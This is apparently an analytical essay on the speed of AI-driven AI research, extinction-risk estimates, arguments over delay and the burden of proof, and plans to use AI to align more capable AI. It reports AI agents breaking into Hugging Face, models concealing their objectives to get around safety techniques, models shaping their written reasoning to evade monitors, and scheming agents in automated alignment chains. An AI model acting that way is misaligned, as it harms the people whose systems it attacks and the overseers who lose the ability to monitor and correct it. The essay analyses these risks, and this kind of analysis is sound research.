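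Claude's judgment about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

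Anthropic argues that this weakness may not slow AI research much. In its view, big new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but a researcher with poor judgment can waste a lot of computing power on well-executed experiments that weren't worth running.

The best public evidence on whether models are improving faster comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured model performance rather than the amount of code or tokens produced, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks and including models the company had not released. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It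 tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that the acceleration was not due to faster growth in the computing power used for training.

METR's central estimate from the index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Progress has therefore fairly clearly sped up, but it is much less certain that its pace has doubled.

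Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The evaluators reported no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

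Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described a considerable speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2x, and that an overall speedup above 2x seemed plausible to the company, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

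Anthropic's safety framework requires the company to recognize "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

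OpenAI's November figures are some evidence on the other side. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user noticed that OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Grendel1209 argued that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should be seeing something similar, since its models are not far behind. The leveling off doesn't refute METR, because researchers could be running better experiments instead of more of them, but it is consistent with researchers being limited by computing power or human judgment.

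### What Pachocki and Amodei expect

Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the speed of progress since 2023 could continue into recursive self-improvement. In mid-2023, OpenAI got its first convincing results from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Three years later, such models carry out research projects and find computer security flaws. Pachocki writes that if development stays on its current path, the next few years will probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", and the systems will increasingly drive their own development.

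OpenAI has some control over whether the condition in this forecast is met. Pachocki says the company could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but it prioritizes self-improvement and automated alignment research because they seem more urgent. If AI becomes good at AI research sooner than at other sciences, this will be partly because developers chose to prioritize it.

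Amodei makes a stronger claim about the present. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down. METR's findings support much of this for Anthropic, including the role of AI. But METR dates the acceleration to late 2025 and thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more at that stage. Amodei was also describing the whole industry, for which METR's lower figure of 1.4 is probably the better guide.

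Other people at Anthropic expect AI to build its own successors soon. Its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Clark also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*. The business professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in it, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Investors were putting large sums into start-ups working on self-improvement at the time, so developers could benefit from seeming close to it. But Amodei and Pachocki were both using the acceleration to argue for restraint, which suggests that they weren't only trying to attract money.

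### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A simple model shows what would decide the speed of the loop once AI did all the research. Let A stand for software capability, meaning how much useful work AI can do with a fixed supply of chips. Better software then amounts to more researchers, so research effort rises in step with A. The model is:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Here λ (lambda) is the return to research effort, and β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When A doubles, the extra effort alone would make A grow about 52% faster, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52. But researchers have used up the easier ideas, which cuts the growth rate by about 24%. Together, the two effects make A grow about 15% faster. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second takes about 10.4.

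If λ and β are equal, the effects cancel out and every doubling takes 12 months. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

| λ−β | Months for each of five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | About 46 months |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | About 81 months |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as capable, so even the slowest case would transform the technology within seven years. The cases differ much more after that. With a balance of −0.2, the doublings keep getting further apart, while with a balance of 0.2 they get closer together so quickly that the formula fits infinitely many into about 93 months. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. It can't literally happen, because something the model leaves out, such as the time an experiment takes, would limit the growth first.

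Nobody has shown convincingly which case is right. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of the Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues, cites estimates that the returns to software research could be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but calls the evidence inconclusive. In the model's terms, the balance could well be positive.

The answer also depends on how much experiments matter. If a million automated researchers have to share the chips that a thousand used before, many will be waiting their turn, and λ will be lower. In the example above, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.2 would change the balance from 0.2 to −0.2. However, the model holds the supply of chips fixed, while companies are buying more very quickly, so progress could stay fast for years even if the balance were negative.

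METR's finding doesn't settle the matter either. With a balance of 0.2, two doublings of A would make growth only about a third faster, whereas METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic roughly doubled within about a year. METR's index doesn't measure A directly, but a jump that large probably comes more from AI taking over people's work than from improvements speeding up further improvements. Gains from taking over work can be very large, but they end when there is no human work left to take over. After that, the pace depends on λ, β and the supply of chips.

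This is a reason to be cautious about the most dramatic extrapolations. Cotra writes that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and Mowshowitz says much the same about full recursive self-improvement, but both say explicitly that the extrapolation is naive. Still, skeptics have been surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

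### A forecast that was too cautious

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. OpenAI was fairly confident that AI would be capable of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

The significant mathematical results from AI came in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao said the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher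 Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also found with AI that month.

OpenAI's prediction was wrong by at least a year and a half, and its own model disproved it within about six months. The company guessed too low even though it had access to its unreleased systems. This is evidence against the assumption that developers always exaggerate, although it is only one forecast.

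Progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI will master AI research just as quickly. Software can often check whether a proof is right, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Testing whether a new training method is better can take weeks of computing time, and the result may still not hold for a larger model. However, some of the new results are about algorithms, and better algorithms are part of what AI researchers look for.

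### Why change outside the laboratories may be slower

In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. These timelines are long by the standards of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a government that believed there was a one-in-five chance of such an intelligence explosion within about two years would still have good reason to prepare for it.

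Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the developers about what will determine how fast AI changes the world. Their main claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) is that people and organizations will matter more than AI's capabilities. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The three authors accept that AI is transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

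Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Much of the developers' evidence is consistent with this gap. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and Claude is far better at speeding up a given piece of code than at improving on a researcher's good idea. Anthropic's strongest counterevidence is that Claude's success rate on its engineers' most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Here too, Claude graded the results, and the tasks were mostly problems somebody had already decided were worth solving.

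The developers partly agree that institutions will limit how quickly AI changes daily life. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant" even with much better tools. Anthropic concedes that greater intelligence cannot reveal a drug's effects over decades of use, or make an election possible before the constitution allows it. It expects most people to experience change at the pace of these bottlenecks, even if laboratories run at the speed of their computers.

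If that is right, many of the benefits of superintelligence will arrive more slowly than the technology, as will some of the disruption to jobs. A hospital, for example, can take two years to adopt a new system. Institutions do much less to slow harms that need nobody's approval, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Slow institutions may even make such harms worse, because the people who repair software or write new rules work at the institutions' pace. Anthropic says its model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks of its program for securing important software, and that the difficulty now is fixing them fast enough.

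## How the statements reason under uncertainty

Nobody knows how soon superintelligence will arrive or how hard it will be to control. People who agree about that can still recommend opposite things, because they disagree about what to do when they don't know. The developers' statements and the replies to them contain four responses:

- **Plan for several scenarios.** Anthropic did this in 2023, when it described easy, difficult and hopeless versions of the safety problem.
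- **Act as if the worst case were real.** OpenAI promised in 2023 to treat the risks of AGI as existential.
- **Learn by proceeding.** OpenAI's 2025 statement calls this "embracing uncertainty".
- **Wait until someone has shown that the system is safe.** A MIRI researcher argued for this in reply to OpenAI's 2025 statement.

Most developers mix these responses, and it is often hard to tell which one would win if they conflicted.

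### Anthropic's three scenarios

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it finds even near-future systems very hard to predict, so it declines to commit to one view of how difficult safety will be.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely good enough | Speed up beneficial uses and perhaps help policymakers with the remaining risks |
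| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this, warn the world and help prevent dangerous development |

Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenario, where extra safety work would make the most difference. This is a sensible way to choose research projects, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to build the next model, because Anthropic itself says nobody should develop very advanced AI in the pessimistic scenario.

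Anthropic's rule was to always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. But it did not define "sufficient", and it warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists.

Passing a safety test can be weak evidence against the pessimistic scenario. Suppose a developer puts the chance of that scenario at 20%. Its model then passes a test that it would pass 90% of the time in the pessimistic scenario and 95% of the time in the others. The chance of the pessimistic scenario falls only to about 19%. Ten passes would lower it to about 13%, but only if the tests were independent, which tests from a single laboratory probably aren't.

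By October 2026, Anthropic was warning that this evidence might get worse. Nolan reported that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company had told investors its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Under the 2023 rule, that is a reason to take the pessimistic scenario more seriously.

Amodei wrote a month later that he believed safe AI was possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The default seems to have changed, since in 2023 Anthropic wanted evidence before it would set the pessimistic scenario aside, while in 2026 Amodei wanted evidence before fully acting on it. The two positions don't directly contradict each other, because a company can take a possibility seriously without halting, and Amodei was also arguing for going slower.

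### What OpenAI concludes from not knowing

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious and that it would be delighted if they were right, but that it was going to "operate as if these risks are existential". This pledge sounds like the strictest of the developers' commitments.

Taken literally, this might rule out building AGI at all until the danger had gone. OpenAI drew the milder conclusion that it should become more cautious as its systems approached AGI. It supported independent audits before release and thought the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. It rejected stopping AGI development "forever" because the benefits would be so great. That position is easy to accept, but it leaves open whether to stop for a limited time, such as five years.

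In 2025 OpenAI justified iterative deployment by a principle of "embracing uncertainty", taking uncertainty as a reason to proceed and learn more, whereas in the 2023 pledge it was a reason to assume the worst. A developer can do both as long as no single step could be irreversible, but under the worst-case assumption a step might be irreversible.

OpenAI also planned for two scenarios in November 2025. In one, AI behaves like earlier technologies, so society has time to adapt and ordinary policy works. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, ordinary regulation can't do much, and developers have to work closely with several governments. OpenAI placed the AI of that time in the first scenario and wanted minimal extra regulation for it, but did not say how to tell if the second had begun.

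The same text comes closest to a promise to wait. OpenAI wrote that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". But the condition doesn't cover training such a system or using it inside the company.

### Acting before there is evidence of harm

For most risks, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend "observe and mitigate", their version of iterative deployment. They worry that rules made too early can backfire, and point out that US airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

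Shah and colleagues don't think developers can wait to observe severe harm before responding to it, because the first case they observe could be the disaster. By severe harm they mean harm large enough to significantly damage humanity as a whole. A developer therefore has to prepare before it has clear evidence of the dangerous ability, and precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be unnecessary or counterproductive. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

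They respond by working now on dangers that could follow from foreseeable improvements and leaving more speculative ones until there is more evidence. For example, they defer the novel risks of superintelligence. They also defer "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns during use, because in 2025 they thought models were still too weak at that kind of learning. Waiting is safe only if the evidence arrives before the danger, so the approach depends on their assumption that progress is continuous.

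The statements cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent for acting without evidence. Its scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this by detonating one, so they ruled it out by theoretical analysis.

The Manhattan Project precedent is less reassuring than it looks, because the physicists had a theory good enough to calculate whether a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. If they had been unable to do that calculation, the cautious choice would have been not to test the bomb. Pachocki writes that AI researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the company.

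### How plainly the statements name extinction

Altman was blunter before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it might wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some unrelated goal. That June he told an interviewer that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). In the same interview he said that if he were president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety, so he seems to have taken the risk seriously even though the earlier remark sounds like a joke.

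OpenAI has been less consistent as a company. In February 2023 it used the word "existential" and warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world". That July it explicitly warned of human extinction when it announced its superalignment team. In March 2025 the worst outcome it listed was "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and in November it described the risks as "potentially catastrophic". Pachocki's 2026 essay is grave throughout but never uses the word "extinction".

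The MIRI researcher complains that the March 2025 statement does not explicitly mention extinction, and wants OpenAI to acknowledge the threat consistently and without euphemism. OpenAI's phrase has the advantage of covering both extinction and a future in which people survive under the permanent rule of a machine or a dictator. But a reader new to the subject could easily miss that it includes everyone dying.

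The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus mention "existential risks to humanity", while the founders' letter to shareholders in the same document warns more gently that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Individual researchers made the plainest statements of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

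Coxon had just quit in protest, but Hubinger still worked there and had less reason to exaggerate. If they are right, the mild wording of many official statements is a poor guide to what people at these companies think. How plainly people write about extinction also seems to depend more on who they are and whom they are writing for than on the year.

### What the probability estimates show

Hubinger also gave a figure of more than 10% within the next decade for superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

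Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several other estimates, including one by Nobel Prize winner and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports a broader survey of machine learning researchers, conducted by AI Impacts in 2022.

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Outcome |
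|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Typical researcher, 2022 survey | 5% | AI causes extinction or something similarly severe |
| Typical researcher, 2022 survey | 10% | The same, through loss of control of advanced AI |

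These people are not all estimating the same thing. Things could go really, really badly without humanity going extinct, yet Nolan's October report gives Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity. Only Hubinger's estimate has a time limit.

The survey answers are inconsistent. The question about extinction from losing control of AI produced a higher figure than the question about extinction from AI in general, even though the first outcome is one case of the second and so can't be more likely. This suggests that wording alone can change such estimates a great deal.

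Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, because there are none. If humanity survives to 2036, that will not show that a 10% forecast of extinction was wrong. Axios calls the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate" and notes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to become alignment researchers, and colleagues influence each other, so similar estimates from different researchers are not independent evidence.

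The estimates still show that some of the people closest to the technology take extinction seriously, and they would matter even if they were inaccurate. If Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, the chance of everyone dying within a decade is still about 1%, and almost nobody would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

Outsiders are better able to check another of Hubinger's claims, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. This conditional forecast is more useful for making a decision than a single overall probability because it includes a condition that developers could change.

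This is close to Amodei's argument that people's choices change the risk of building AI, so it isn't like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He points to how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something seems wrong. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small.

Amodei's own estimate is still meaningful, since a forecast can include a guess about what people will choose. But most of those choices are not Anthropic's. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is about 19%. If one of them eliminates its own risk, the total falls to about 14%. If it instead halves its own risk and persuades the other three to do the same, the total falls to about 10%. That supports Amodei's "Race to the Top", his hope that competitors will copy good practices,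 provided they do copy them.

### The burden of proof

The MIRI researcher thinks that OpenAI's principle of embracing uncertainty puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

1. OpenAI is trying to create something far more intelligent than humanity.
2. OpenAI does not know how to control it.
3. OpenAI thinks it could cause human extinction.
4. Anyone who exposes everyone else to such a danger must show that the disaster will not happen. Other people do not have to prove that it will.
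5. OpenAI has not shown this.
6. OpenAI should therefore stop racing to build it.

The first three premises come largely from OpenAI, which said in 2023 that its alignment methods would not scale to superintelligence and that the result could be extinction. To support the fifth, the researcher can quote OpenAI's admission that its hope of using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven".

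Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Regulators already apply something like it to new drugs and nuclear reactors. Companies can sell many ordinary products first and pay compensation if something goes wrong, but that can't work for extinction. Anthropic's prospectus says that even for lesser AI catastrophes, the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the losses.

But the premise is too strong if it requires certainty. Nobody can prove that a new system has no chance of causing a disaster, and Amodei says the risk can never be precisely zero. A workable version would need a maximum acceptable probability and someone to decide whether a developer has met it, but the MIRI researcher specifies neither the probability nor who would decide.

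The researcher also compares OpenAI's statements about uncertainty with a 1954 advertisement in which tobacco companies questioned the statistics on lung cancer, and a 1997 advertisement in which Mobil expected science to provide better answers on global warming within a decade. The tobacco comparison is somewhat unfair, because those companies cast doubt on the danger of their product, while OpenAI openly acknowledges the danger of its own. The researcher also takes OpenAI to mean that only building frontier AI produces meaningful evidence, but OpenAI wrote of learning from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves some room for theory. Still, the companies are alike in the way that matters, because each treated uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

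Pachocki has since accepted part of the argument. He writes that confidence in safety has to constrain AI scaling, and he wants governments or outside auditors to enforce safety standards that developers must meet before continuing. Developers would then bear some of the burden of proof, though at each stage they would have to show only that the next step was safe enough.

### Three replies

Developers' most common reply is that others will build superintelligence anyway. Shah and colleagues warn that restraint by careful developers may accomplish little if a careless one races ahead. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as caught in a race, believing that no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, also said companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Amodei's version of the argument is that authoritarian states must not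 build superintelligence first.

This argument is a good reply to the demand that one company stop alone. It is a much weaker argument against all the companies stopping together. Every company can also make it about the others, so if they all sincerely believe they are the most responsible, they will all keep going.

Another reply is that delay does irreversible harm. During a year's delay, people will die of diseases that AI might have helped cure. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. He thinks little time remains to use the best models to secure critical computer systems, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The need for defense justifies some work much better than other work. For example, repairing hospital software with an existing model helps defenders without requiring a more dangerous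 model.

In a 2023 text, Anthropic argued that some evidence about safety comes only from capable systems. Some dangers may appear only near human-level ability, and some safety methods don't work on small models. Developers also have to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic added that if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably come only from working with them.

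The MIRI researcher answers that "scientific honor" does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that would probably kill everyone. Anthropic has the better argument for systems well short of that danger, because researchers need something to study. That is a reason to have a capable model, but a developer that already has one could study it for a year before training the next.

### A year's delay in numbers

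Suppose a developer could finish a superintelligence now or in a year. If it goes ahead now, there is a 10% chance of an irreversible loss such as human extinction. If it spends another year on safety work, the chance is 8%. Let L be the value of everything that would be lost, and B the value of having the benefits of superintelligence a year earlier. The delay is worthwhile if:

0.02 × L > B, or L > 50 × B

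So the developer should wait if humanity stands to lose more than 50 times what it would gain from an extra year of superintelligence.

If we count only lives, cutting the risk of extinction by two percentage points saves an average of 160 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive. About 60 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths, the delay would save more lives than it lost, though this result depends on the assumptions.

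| Assumption | Risk without delay | Risk with delay | Average lives saved by the change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 8% | 160 million |
| Higher risk to begin with | 25% | 23% | 160 million |
| Rivals continue, so the delay changes little | 10% | 9.8% | 16 million |
| A less careful rival takes the lead | 10% | 11% | −80 million |

Whether to wait depends here on how much the year would change the chance of doom, so arguing over whether that chance starts at 10% or 25% doesn't settle the question. Hubinger's estimate and the others in the earlier table don't show how large that change would be.

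If rivals continue and the delay saves only 16 million lives on average, it is worthwhile only if superintelligence would have prevented fewer than 16 million deaths in that year. That is quite possible, because hospitals are slow to adopt new treatments. If a less careful rival takes the lead, the delay does harm, and including future generations in L increases that harm. People who care enormously about the distant future can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to wait, depending on what they expect competitors to do.

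How long to wait depends on how much further delay reduces the risk. Suppose a second year would cut the risk from 8% to 7%, and a third from 7% to 6.5%. These cuts would save an expected 80 million and 40 million lives. A developer that thought 60 million people would die for each year of waiting would wait two years and then go ahead, with a 7% chance of killing everyone. If it also counted future generations, it would probably wait longer. By the MIRI researcher's standard, it could not go ahead at 7%, because it would still not have shown that the disaster won't happen.

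## The plan to use AI to align more capable AI

Delaying superintelligence by a year lowers the risk only if somebody uses the year to make it safer. Developers increasingly expect AI to do much of that work. Under this plan, people would first align a system about as good as humans at alignment research. That system would help them align a more capable successor, which would help align the next one.

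### Why people need help with supervision

Developers usually align a model by relying on people's judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. Suppose two AI systems each write 200,000 lines of software for a power grid, and one program has a flaw that an engineer would need months to find. The engineer will prefer whichever program looks better, so training will reward writing programs that look good, even if they are flawed.

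Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between AI and its overseers widens, especially when AI works at great speed and scale. They see no fundamental barrier to AI exceeding human ability, so their plan doesn't rely on human overseers alone. In a footnote to its July 2023 announcement of the Superalignment team, OpenAI also raised the concern that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

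Researchers call the proposed remedy scalable oversight. One AI system looks for mistakes in another's work, and a person judges the mistakes it reports. An engineer who can't review the whole power-grid program can still check a claim that one line makes it crash. In a method called debate, two systems argue about an answer and a person judges the point that decides the argument. These methods could still miss a flaw if both systems have the same blind spot.

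### How each generation would align the next

OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To align this first researcher, OpenAI would train it with AI-assisted evaluation, a form of scalable oversight, and study how the training carried over to tasks that nobody could supervise. It would also automate the search for bad behavior and for problems inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

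*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), sets out the cycle more formally. In their sketch, human researchers and many copies of Agent N study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People delegate more of the work each time. The cycle works only if Agent 0 isn't scheming and each step up in capability is small enough for the previous agent to cope with.

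Small risks add up over such a chain. If each handover has a 95% chance of going right, the chance that ten in a row go right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. A failure that somebody notices needn't be a disaster, because the developer can stop and try again, so the chance of an unnoticed failure matters most.

### From Superalignment to the 2028 target

OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027, but the Superalignment team ended in 2024. Jan Leike, who led it with Sutskever, left that May over how OpenAI prioritized safety, according to the Longterm Wiki.

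In 2025, after the team had disbanded, OpenAI still believed that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence, though it conceded that this was "not yet proven". It cited as evidence AI-written critiques that helped people notice flaws, and its use of o1's reasoning to improve o1's own alignment. The MIRI researcher objected that the work on critiques dated from June 2022, a year before OpenAI said that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence. The objection is only partly fair, because in 2023 OpenAI treated AI-assisted evaluation as part of the solution to that problem. Still, old results with weak models give little support to such an ambitious plan.

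Google DeepMind's plan is more limited. Shah and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for improving people's ability to judge a system's output, partly with AI's help, so that the judgments are good enough to train on. In case training fails, they add security measures that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. They say their approach isn't primarily aimed at building AI that does safety research, though developers could adapt it for that. An AI that only supervises applies methods people have chosen, whereas an automated researcher might choose the methods itself and eventually the standards for judging them.

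Leike, now at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers don't have to align superintelligence directly. They only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Such a model would be near human level and working in their own field, so they could read and understand its work.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, supports this plan by arguing that building an aligned AI as good as the best human alignment researchers can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher, and would then have a much faster workforce for the remaining work. This is a good reason to try building the AI researcher first, but, as Carlsmith says, it doesn't show that people can build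 either.

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028 "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The plan has changed since 2023, when OpenAI wanted to build an alignment researcher. The system it wants now could also be used to make AI more capable. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and can't assume that safety work will keep pace.

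### Pachocki's account of what could go wrong

The fullest account of the technical problem from inside OpenAI is Pachocki's September 2026 essay, which distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to achieve the goal it has been given. Value alignment means that it follows general principles and acts reasonably even when its instructions conflict or its situation is new. If a manager asks an agent to help win a contract, a goal-aligned agent tries to win it, while a value-aligned agent would also leave a competitor's unprotected files alone, even if nobody had mentioned them and nobody was watching. Pachocki concedes that the boundary is blurry, because understanding a goal fully means working out the values behind it. In 2025 he had presented these as two layers of a five-layer safety model, which The Decoder described. The other layers covered reliability,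 resistance to attack and the safety of the wider system.

In the long run, Pachocki cares mostly about value alignment, and he thinks the main difficulty is generalization. Smarter systems work with more abstract ideas, alongside many other AIs, and in situations less like their training. Their values have to generalize to these conditions, whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

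Developers mainly use two kinds of alignment training, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each. The first rewards good behavior while the model learns to achieve goals, usually by having another AI grade its actions against written principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The second builds on what the model has learned from human writing, for example by training it on texts that encourage aligned behavior. But if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to adjust its good-sounding thoughts to fit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model probably showed this.

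Both weaknesses matter for the plan because an automated alignment researcher is a model trained on very difficult objectives and then applied to problems nobody has solved.

Researchers can't predict how a model will generalize, so they have to test it. Pachocki calls the ability to test alignment methods arguably even more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI has relied most on reading its models' written reasoning. During training, it tries to grade only the results and not the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says reading the reasoning is becoming less dependable. A model's reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to grade. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal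 activity will help.

Even so, Pachocki wants to go ahead with automated research and aim it at alignment, alongside coordinated slowdowns. One of his reasons is that past advances in alignment have been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, reading a model's reasoning became possible only once there were reasoning models.

### The gap between two thresholds

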